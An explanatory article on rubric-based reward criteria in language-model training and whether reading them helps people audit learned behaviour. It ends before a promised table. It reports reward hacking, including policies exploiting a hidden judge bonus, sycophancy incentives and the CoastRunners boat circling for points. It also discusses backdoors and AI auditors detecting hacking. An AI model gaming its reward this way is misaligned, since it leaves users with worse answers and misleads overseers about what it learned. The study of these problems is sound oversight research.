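# Do readable reward criteria help people audit what an AI model learned?

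## What is a readable reward criterion, and how does it train a model?

A readable reward criterion is a plain-language statement of something that raises or lowers a language model's score during training, such as "asks for the patient's location". Developers first train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to continue text, then train them further to give the kind of answers the developers want. In much of this second stage, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since 2025, many developers have written the scoring criteria as a readable list, called a rubric, which a second language model applies. Supporters hold that this makes training easier to oversee because people can read what it rewards. An audit tries to find out what a model has learned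 to do and why. Whether the criteria help with that depends on how each one changes the model during training.

### The training loop

The technique is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule for producing responses to prompts.

Training is a loop. The software draws a prompt, such as a patient's question, from a large collection. The policy generates several responses, called rollouts, which differ because it picks each word partly by chance. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-reward rollouts slightly more probable and low-reward ones slightly less. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this loop at the data company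 Scale AI on about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 rollouts for each.

### Where the reward comes from

For mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's final answer with the known one or by running the policy's code against tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as an improvement on learning from human feedback because it doesn't need any. The rule is exact, and anyone who reads code can read it. But no short program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is complete, clear and safe.

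The older method for such tasks is a reward model. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and a neural network learns to predict their choices. The network can then score new responses without human raters. Its output is a score with no criteria attached, so nobody can look up why one response beat another. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models tend to pick up superficial patterns in the preferred responses, such as length, formatting quirks and the raters' biases.

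A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, often specific to one prompt. A language model called the *judge* (some papers say "verifier" or "grader") decides whether a response meets each criterion. A sample rubric in *AMARIS* (2026) gives one point if the model "acknowledges the user's premise", subtracts two if it "exhibits sycophancy" (flattering agreement), and gives three if it recognises and refuses a harmful instruction. In the template from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge reads the user's question, the response and one criterion at a time, and each criterion must allow a verdict of yes, part or no. The method can be cheap. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), with 402 prompts and about seven criteria for each, the judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps.

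Developers also combine these sources. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it used what it calls a generative reward model, with separate rubrics for each prompt, according to its technical report as quoted in Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*. Despite the name, this is a judge in the sense above, because it scores against written criteria.

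### A short history

The rubric comes from educational measurement, where teachers use it to make marking consistent. Written principles entered language model training in 2022 with Constitutional AI, introduced by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) explains that a language model replaced the human rater and chose the better response using principles from a fixed list, the constitution. A reward model learned from those choices, so the principles reached the policy indirectly. Rule Based Rewards (2024) instead used plain-language rules as direct rewards, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). For HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured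 Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Those criteria were used for testing, but in July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues made prompt-specific rubrics the training reward, and DeepSeek V3.2 followed that December. By 2026 Shan and Shao could list nineteen rubric-guided methods for text, images, audio and agents. Rubrics had also grown in size, and *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored items.

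### From criteria to a number

The judge's verdicts have to become one reward. For a prompt *x* with *k* criteria, let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion *j*, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge finds that response *y* meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues compute

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The reward is the share of the available points that the response earned. Dividing by the total makes rewards comparable between a prompt with twenty criteria and one with seven. Checking an answer with a program is a special case in which the only criterion is "matches the known answer" and the program replaces the judge.

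One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. It is close to an answer key, with five points for applying the right formula, five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, four for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and two for interpreting a laboratory value. A language model wrote this rubric and those for the other prompts from reference answers.

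Penalties need a different formula. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give a response the full weight of an undesirable criterion when it avoids the fault, then divide the response's points by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Under that formula, the sample rubric from *AMARIS* has six possible points, and a response that does nothing on the list still gets two of them for not being sycophantic, which is a reward of 0.33.

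There are many other variants, and some affect how a person should read the rubric. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) drops the weights and scores the fraction of items satisfied, minus a penalty for bad formatting or excessive length. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) first gave half credit for partial satisfaction, then switched to all-or-nothing scoring. In the weighted-sum runs of Gunjal and colleagues, the weights came from the criteria's labels: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". The fives and twos in the bicarbonate rubric therefore only approximate the training weights.

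Their best variant replaced the sum with a single score from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole rubric, including its labels. Policies trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than policies whose judge had no rubric. People can still read every criterion, but the weight the judge gives each one isn't written down. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights are easier to interpret, though harder to tune.

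### How scores change the policy

Whether a reward of 0.5 is good depends on how hard the prompt is. Training therefore usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needed a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. It is still used to train frontier models, and DeepSeek reports using it for its 2026 V4 models.

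In a hypothetical example, a patient with a stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open, asks how often to have check-ups and whether this varies by region. The policy writes two responses. Response A says only that guidelines vary by region, and Response B only asks where the patient lives. The judge grades both correctly.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
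| Asks for the patient's location | 5 | not met | met |
| Gives a check-up frequency | 3 | not met | not met |
| Notes that guidelines vary by region | 2 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 2/10 = 0.2 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Reward minus the group mean of 0.35 | | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The last row shows each response's advantage. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage, such as B, and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, such as A. In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so the update does not single out the phrase that satisfied the criterion.

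A criterion that every response meets, or that none does, adds the same amount to each score, so subtracting the mean removes its effect. The check-up frequency is worth three of the ten points, but it has no influence on this update because neither response gives one. Whether training encourages or discourages a response also depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose the policy had written a third response that met all three criteria and earned 1.0. The group mean would rise to 0.57 and B's advantage would fall to about −0.07. Training would then discourage B, even though the rubric was the same and the grading was still correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on a completion's value relative to its peers.

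The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the stent example, this turns −0.15 and +0.15 into −1 and +1. Any two unequal scores, however close, would also give −1 and +1. Raschka writes that the open model Olmo 3's training omits the division because it inflates the updates from prompts on which all rewards are nearly alike, while DeepSeek V3.2's training keeps it. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* also keeps the policy from changing too fast by capping how much one update can gain from altering a response's probability and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

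Rubric scores can also train a model without GRPO. Gaebler and colleagues had their models write several candidate responses to each prompt, picked the one with the highest weighted score and trained the model to imitate it.

### Four things an auditor might confuse

The designers included the criterion "asks for the patient's location" because they want patients to get advice that fits where they live. They may never have written this intention down, and the formula has no term for it.

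The written criterion consists of the text a person can read and its weight. In the stent rubric, a question about location carries as much weight as the other two criteria combined. Reading the rubric reveals weightings like this, which the designers might or might not choose if asked.

The applied criterion is the rule the judge follows when it gives credit. It can differ from the written criterion even when the judge makes no mistake, because judges also follow grading instructions that are not part of the rubric. In their template, Mahmoud and colleagues tell the judge to credit a criterion containing "such as" when the response offers only one of the listed examples. A response that mentions only LED bulbs therefore satisfies a criterion that lists thermostats, LED bulbs and unplugged devices as examples. Readings of a single phrase can also differ widely, as with sycophancy. A judge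 that sees a single response cannot easily tell flattery from honest agreement, so Gaebler and colleagues had their judge compare the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The judge may also be trained. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained one to reproduce the median verdict of several frontier models on each criterion.

The policy may not learn what the rubric describes, because the rubric is usually not part of its input. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the input was only the user's message. The policy learns from the rewards alone, and several habits would explain why B beat A: asking where people live, answering medical questions with a question, or keeping replies very short. Rewards on other prompts and rollouts will reinforce some of these habits more than others, but the text of the criterion does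 not determine which ones the policy keeps.

Researchers call the score that training maximises the *proxy reward*, to distinguish it from the quality people want. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. As Mahmoud and colleagues put it, rubric training optimises the policy to pass the rubric under the judging procedure used in training, not to satisfy the aim behind it. Reward hacking can therefore happen even when every verdict is correct. A policy that moves from A to B and stays there has raised its reward from 0.2 to 0.5, but if the conversation ends at that point, the patient still does not know when to come in for a check-up.

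## What is claimed for readable criteria, and what would test the claim?

The case for readable criteria began as a criticism of human feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out that training on human preferences usually takes tens of thousands of labels. Developers often keep these labels private, and publishing them would not help much, because nobody could read them all and summarise their combined effect. Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with about ten plain-language principles, partly to make it easier to see what governs AI behaviour.

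Only part of the reward became readable. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and these were combined with the AI's labels to train one opaque reward model. Bai and colleagues also warned that using AI to supervise AI could obscure how decisions are made. As a partial remedy, they had the judging model write out its reasoning before choosing between two responses.

Later statements of the claim are often stronger. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the view that humans "can easily specify, inspect, and understand the principles the AI system is following". People can inspect the principles a developer wrote down, but they can't tell from the text alone whether the trained policy follows them. Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics a "transparent alternative to opaque reward modeling", and OpenAI describes human-designed rubrics as "interpretable and steerable by construction".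 In *ARCANE*, Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026) want interpretable reward models so that stakeholders can "understand and audit model objectives".

Anthropic made a related claim in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for Claude. The earlier version listed standalone principles, and the new one explains the reasons for them. Anthropic writes that publishing it lets people understand which of Claude's behaviours are "intended versus unintended". This claim is modest, because a reader who knows the intention still has to find out what the model does. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals, but that transparency about the company's intentions still matters.

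### The best case for the claim

Written criteria give people something specific to argue about, which a reward model's parameters do not. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgment for now, on the grounds that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A critic can reject that reason, propose another ranking, or point to a case that this ranking handles badly.

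Publication also makes changes visible. In a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution but was speaking only for himself, gave the example of Anthropic replacing the document with an instruction to do whatever its chief executive says. If Anthropic had to publish that change, the public would know and could protest. This benefit does not require anyone to predict the model's behaviour in detail.

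The best experimental support comes from Gaebler and colleagues, who split Anthropic's constitution into separate criteria. To weight them, they asked three open models to rank responses in line with the constitution, then calculated which weights on 89 of the criteria best predicted each model's rankings. For Google's Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so flattering agreement would have raised the reward even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

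The researchers could see the mistake and replace it with a penalty. To test the result, they asked the trained models to rate the same piece of writing after the user said they liked it or disliked it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including for a type of text not used in training. An ordinary reward model could have contained the same incentive without any readable line that showed it. But reading the constitution alone would have misled an auditor, because the fault was in the fitted weights.

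Sycophancy was already a well-known problem, and the researchers had written a criterion for it, so this did not test whether auditors can discover an unknown fault. They also note that their imitation training does not show whether reinforcement learning would produce reward hacking.

Their other experiment on bias did compare readable rewards with opaque ones. They added gender stereotypes to the preference labels, then trained models to recommend jobs. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, while the rubric-based ones mostly did not. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by demographic group but could not express which group should benefit, so the reward had little capacity to learn the stereotype. That is a good reason to use rubrics, but the protection did not depend on anyone reading them.

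### Limits on what readers can see

The original complaint about human labels can also apply to rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical prompts with 7 to 20 criteria each, or 140,000 to 400,000 criteria in total. Each criterion is far easier to understand than a preference label, and an auditor can search or sample them. But as with the labels, nobody can read them all and work out their combined effect.

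A short document can instead fail to tell readers what the model will do. Carlsmith says this is true of Claude's constitution in many cases, because it often asks for holistic judgment. The training data and some of the training methods are also not public. Claude helps produce that data, so in practice "ethical" partly means what Claude takes it to mean when generating the data. The criteria written in the document can therefore differ from those applied in training. Carlsmith adds that readers could not use the text to rule out a backdoor, such as a password that makes the model help with a bioweapon.

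Rubrics also leave the judge opaque. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes scoring by language model judges as hard to inspect, reproduce or contest, and proposes scoring with executable code instead of having a model interpret the criteria each time. People could then read the rules, branches and penalties that produce the score. The paper acknowledges that such rules can still encode bias or reward superficial features of the text.

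### Three uses of the criteria

People might use readable criteria to predict a model's behaviour before training, notice problems during training, or explain its behaviour afterwards. Showing that the criteria help with one of these uses would not show that they help with the others. The stent rubric illustrates how these uses differ.

Before training, a developer might read the rubric and try to predict whether the policy will start asking patients where they live without answering their questions. To test this, forecasters would record their predictions before training, since a result can seem obvious once it is known. Researchers would then compare the predictions with the trained policy's responses to new prompts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that people can make such predictions, since 55% of practitioners who saw only the reward functions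 did no better than chance at selecting ones that would improve the policy.

Readable criteria might help people monitoring training know which changes to expect. For example, more questions about location would be normal, while fewer mentions of how often to have check-ups would be a warning. The criteria might also falsely reassure monitors, because a rising score on a sensible-looking item looks like progress. Researchers could test for both effects by measuring how soon monitors notice real problems, how many they miss and how often they raise false alarms.

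After training, an auditor might find that the model answers most medical questions with another question, and blame the location criterion. That explanation is plausible, but an auditor can find a plausible cause for almost any behavior in a long list of criteria. Researchers therefore need cases where they planted the cause themselves. Without such cases, they can remove the suspected criterion, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears.

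Testing any of the three uses requires a comparison group. If auditors with the criteria find a fault 70% of the time, we can't tell whether the criteria helped unless we know how often others find it by studying the model's behaviour alone. The criteria should also be compared with an opaque reward, since that is often the developer's alternative. Both comparisons can be made by training a single policy with a rubric and dividing the auditors into three groups. The first group would see the criteria and the scores, the second would see only the scores, making the reward in effect opaque to them, and the third would see neither. Training separate policies, one with a rubric and one with an ordinary reward model, would be a less clean test because they may learn different faults, and one fault may be easier to catch.

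### What ARCANE measured

In ARCANE, Masters and colleagues ask whether their rubrics are "compact, legible, and auditable by practitioners", and conclude that they are. This question is closer than those in most work on rubrics to whether readable criteria help people audit what a model learned.

In their system, a "manager" model asks a simulated client what they want from a task, such as a spreadsheet or a report, and writes a rubric. A "worker" model, GPT-5, receives the rubric in its prompt and does the task. The researchers used 219 tasks, for which human experts had written 2,601 criteria in all, and held back 44 tasks for evaluation. They trained the manager to write rubrics that led to better work. The learned rubrics were useful for this purpose. When the system picked the best of the worker's eight attempts at each task, the average score was 0.58 with no rubric, 0.74 with the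 trained manager's rubrics and 0.81 with the experts' rubrics.

As evidence that the learned rubrics are auditable, Masters and colleagues counted the criteria in each rubric (about 12) and the tokens in each criterion (17 to 18). They also measured how the weights were spread over basic requirements, correctness and quality, and found the learned rubrics similar to the experts'. Finally, they compared examples themselves and judged the criteria "transparent, auditable, and faithful to human intent".

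These figures measure how easy the rubrics are to read. No practitioner used a rubric to look for a fault, so there were no correct or incorrect findings to count. Nor was any model trained on the rubrics that could then be audited, because GPT-5 followed the rubric as an instruction and its parameters never changed. A rubric could have 12 short, well-balanced criteria and still give an auditor no help if the judge applied them in an unexpected way or the policy learned a shortcut that satisfied them. The stent rubric is even shorter, and it rewards a response that doesn't answer the patient.

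Brevity can remove information that an auditor would want. For a task about laying out vendors' tables at an event, the experts asked for contingency plans for "no-shows, power issues, last-minute changes". The learned criterion is shorter and requires only notes on "expected operational risks", which gives the judge more freedom to decide what counts. Masters and colleagues also acknowledge that the manager could learn criteria that correlate with good work without being what makes it good.

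Research on prediction suggests that short text is not enough to make a model's behavior predictable. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People did well when the algorithm used a concept that was familiar, held together as a single idea, and was applied as they would apply it. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms that simply counted terms. The participants saw no written criteria, so the result is only indirect evidence about rubrics. Still, a dozen separate criteria may not form a single idea, and a token count doesn't measure whether the judge and the reader apply them alike.

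### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well auditors do on the same trained language model with and without access to its reward criteria. The nearest experiment, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested AI auditors on training logs.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical and instruction-following tasks. One judge scored each response against the rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific format. The bonus imitated a hidden bias in the judge, but the researchers could track it separately from the rubric score. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the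 start of the hacking from the gap between the two scores and from how common the feature was among high-scoring responses.

The AI auditors then had to find that starting point. They saw the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores, but not the bonus. The best auditor was an agent built for this task. It compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrowed down when it appeared. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 training steps over the six runs, and 82 of those came from a single run. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

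Every auditor had the rubrics, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped. Wang and colleagues gave the overall scores to one of the simpler monitors and withheld them from another, and the scores did not improve accuracy. The same comparison could test the rubrics. A rubric might help an auditor notice that self-praise was becoming common although no criterion asked for it, or comparing early and late responses might be enough.

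*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers part of a suitable design. The researchers built 56 models with known hidden behaviours and measured how often the same AI investigator succeeded with different sets of tools. Reward criteria could be another tool if the models had been trained with them. The researchers also found that the way they implanted a behaviour greatly affected how hard it was to find, which is another reason to have every group audit the same policy.

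*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people. Of these, 37 received explanations of a game-playing agent's behaviour and 33 received none, and both groups were asked why the agent had failed. The trial measured accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately. A test of whether rubrics help human auditors should do the same, since a clear list of criteria could make auditors more confident without making them more accurate.

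The groups also need comparable amounts of material. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), with Grok as the auditor and a DeepSeek model as the target, the average reward-hacking score rose from 6.78 to 8.27 when the auditor also received a real codebase. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase made almost no difference. Rubrics might likewise change an audit just by giving the auditor more realistic material. An experiment could control for this by giving some auditors a rubric of similar length and subject from an unrelated training run.

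## Can people foresee a policy's behaviour by reading its reward?

In rubric training, it is hard to tell whether a reader misjudged what behaviour a criterion would produce or a judge applied the criterion in an unexpected way. Studies of small games and simulated robots avoid this problem because the reward is usually a formula that software computes exactly as written, with no judge to misapply it. People in these studies still often failed to foresee what a reward would produce, even though the formulas were short and many of these people had training in reinforcement learning.

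### A reward made of four numbers

Two of the studies use a game called Hungry-Thirsty. A simulated agent moves around a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and goes back to the food.

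The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. Here are two versions from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, with the average result of training on each.

| State | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 1.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Steps without hunger after training (of 200) | 31.6 | 1.2 |

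Both versions rank the four states in the same sensible order. But Reward 2 gives the agent points for being hungry as long as it isn't thirsty, so the agent can collect them by waiting at the water. Agents trained on it hardly ever ate.

The researchers asked 11 practitioners with research experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of rewards like these. The practitioners first played the game and watched clips of 12 episodes, ranked from best to worst, then made four choices in each of three conditions. With only the two rewards and the ranked clips, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 93% when they also saw a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and to 95% with a chart comparing the rankings. The paper reports a 41% improvement, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute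 improvement was 28 to 30 percentage points.

A wrong answer usually meant picking a much worse reward. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse reward went without hunger for fewer than two steps, while those trained with the better one did so for between 30 and 52.

Three participants made no mistakes with the reward alone, so the four numbers and the clips contained enough information for some people. Even so, one of the three complained that it was very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six others spent more time when they had only the reward, but still chose worse.

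### What the alignment score computes

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward agrees with a person about which behaviour is better. The person ranks some trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over time. Software adds up the reward each trajectory would earn, ranks them by that total, and compares the two rankings pair by pair:

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

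*P* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only in the person's. The result runs from −1, for reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones. Calculating it doesn't require training an agent on the reward.

The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which beats staying parked despite the large crash penalty. Most people would prefer the parked car. If they agree with the reward on the other five of the six possible pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Parking scores higher only if the crash penalty exceeds 90, which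 a reader can't tell without doing the calculation.

The experiment probably makes the score look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers ranked the 12 episodes by the number of steps without hunger and used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the score came close to revealing the correct answer. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce. The researchers also deliberately picked rewards that rank states by their immediate value, which are likely to mislead readers, so 65% is not an estimate of how well people judge rewards in general. With only 11 participants and one tiny game, the exact percentages could easily change.

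In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a harder task and had practitioners set the weights themselves. Eleven people tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, with a description and pseudocode for each. They all saw pairs of video clips of landings, how much reward their weights gave each landing, and which one an expert preferred. Six of them also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on this group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Tuning was slow in both groups. People adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

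### Experts and their own rewards

People might do better with a reward they wrote themselves, since they know what it is for. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this by watching 30 people write rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. More than half were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. They had an hour, could train agents and see the results before submitting, and could earn a bonus for finishing in the top ten.

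For each submitted reward, the researchers computed the policy that maximised it and checked whether that policy also did the intended task as well as possible. In at least one layout of the grid, 53% of the rewards failed this test. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. This fits the argument in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that designers have particular situations in mind and the same reward can fail in new ones.

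A simple reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step describes the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other rewards to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues trace most of the faulty rewards to people treating the numbers as grades for how good each state is, as 83% of participants did. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. These are reasonable grades, but a learning algorithm maximises the total over time, and the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

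A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the worst case on this grid. Staying at the water earns about 0.3 per step. An agent that reaches the food without getting thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way and about 10 from ten steps of eating before thirst sets in, then loses about 9 on the walk back. Its total is about 3.7 over 28 steps, compared with about 8.4 for staying at the water. An agent that gets thirsty on the way to the food does even worse.

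Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up or how often the agent would visit a state. One participant recognised the problem but still made the mistake. They explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water, yet they submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for exactly that state. It failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

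These failure rates don't transfer directly to auditors, because writing a reward is a different task from predicting what behaviour someone else's reward will produce. But an outside auditor usually knows less about the reward's purpose than the person who wrote it, and may not be able to train test agents.

### What the formula leaves out

Two OpenAI researchers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, misjudged an even simpler reward. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how they trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average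 than human players.

To foresee this, Clark and Amodei would have needed to know that the targets reappear, that three of them fit inside one turning circle, that a boat can time its laps to match, and that crashing would not set the boat back enough to spoil the plan. A description of how the game awards points contains none of these facts. In Hungry-Thirsty, too, the best policy for a reward can change with the distance between two corners. A reader has to search through the possible behaviours in the environment for the one that earns the most reward. People do this badly by hand, which is why developers use learning algorithms for it.

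Sometimes a reader can still rule out a whole class of behaviour from the formula. DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which guides an agent towards a goal by rewarding progress along the way. Such rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns each state a value Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and gives the agent Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) for each move (ignoring the discounting of later rewards). A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing, because the increases and decreases cancel. Anyone who knows this result can check whether a formula is potential-based without training an agent, but there is no comparable test for a list of plain-language criteria.

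CoastRunners shows that a reward can be easy to read and still mislead experts. It is one case, known because it went wrong, so it is not evidence of how often simple rewards produce surprises.

### What training will find

A reader who works out which behaviour earns the most reward may still predict the wrong policy, because training doesn't always find that behaviour. The boat had to come across the lagoon before it could learn to exploit it, and a shorter training run with the same reward might have produced a policy that raced normally.

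Booth and colleagues measured how much an agent's behaviour depends on the training algorithm when the game and reward stay the same. They trained agents on the Hungry-Thirsty game with two standard algorithms, DDQN and A2C, using rewards of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for the four states, in the order of the table above. Over 30 runs of each algorithm, the DDQN agents averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode, and the A2C agents averaged about 3.

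In a larger experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 different rewards while varying the discount factor, which sets how much an algorithm values later rewards compared with immediate ones. They then ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, so knowing which rewards worked well in one setting gave almost no help in predicting which would work well in the other. These figures count performance throughout training, so they mix slow learning with bad final behaviour, both of which matter when forecasting a particular training run.

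Specialists seem to know that reading a reward is not enough to predict a policy's behaviour. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process had tried a reward, looked at the resulting policy and adjusted the reward's numbers until they were satisfied.

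### Better explanations of the reward

If people struggle with a raw formula, a better presentation might help. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT have studied this for robots. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that a person who can see what a robot has got wrong about the reward can teach it more efficiently.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining rewards with different numbers of features, the quantities that a reward assigns weights to. People understood rewards with more features less well and found them more tiring. Showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, which is encouraging for readable criteria. However, complete or nearly complete information increased people's workload. The best alternative was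 abstraction, which groups related features under a broader heading. For complex rewards, it also reduced the workload.

However, a person who understands a reward may still be unable to predict the agent's behaviour. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's, and found two underlying components. The first was whether the person had the features and weights right, and the second was whether the person and the agent would act alike. A test that asks auditors to explain a rubric might therefore measure only the first component.

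Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, gave people summaries of a reward at different levels of detail and measured how well they knew its features and understood the agent's behaviour. One task was about crossing a grid and the other about collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, people knew the features better when the summary preserved more information about the reward. But more informative summaries went with a better understanding of the agent's behaviour only in the grid task. The researchers suspect this is because the colour task's pictures were more complicated, so a better display might fix the problem.

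Another approach, reward-decomposition bars, breaks down an agent's predicted future reward by type, for the action it chose and for the alternatives. A driving agent's bars might show that it expects a lot of reward from changing lanes and little from speeding up. These predictions come from the trained agent, so they give readers information that the reward formula doesn't.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the bars on 124 people without AI training in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and then described how it made decisions. One group saw the bars, another saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the screen the agent attends to), a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

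*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) paired the bars with videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The researchers trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway, with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants recruited online didn't see these rewards and had to work out from the explanations which behaviours each agent valued more. The table shows how often they were right.

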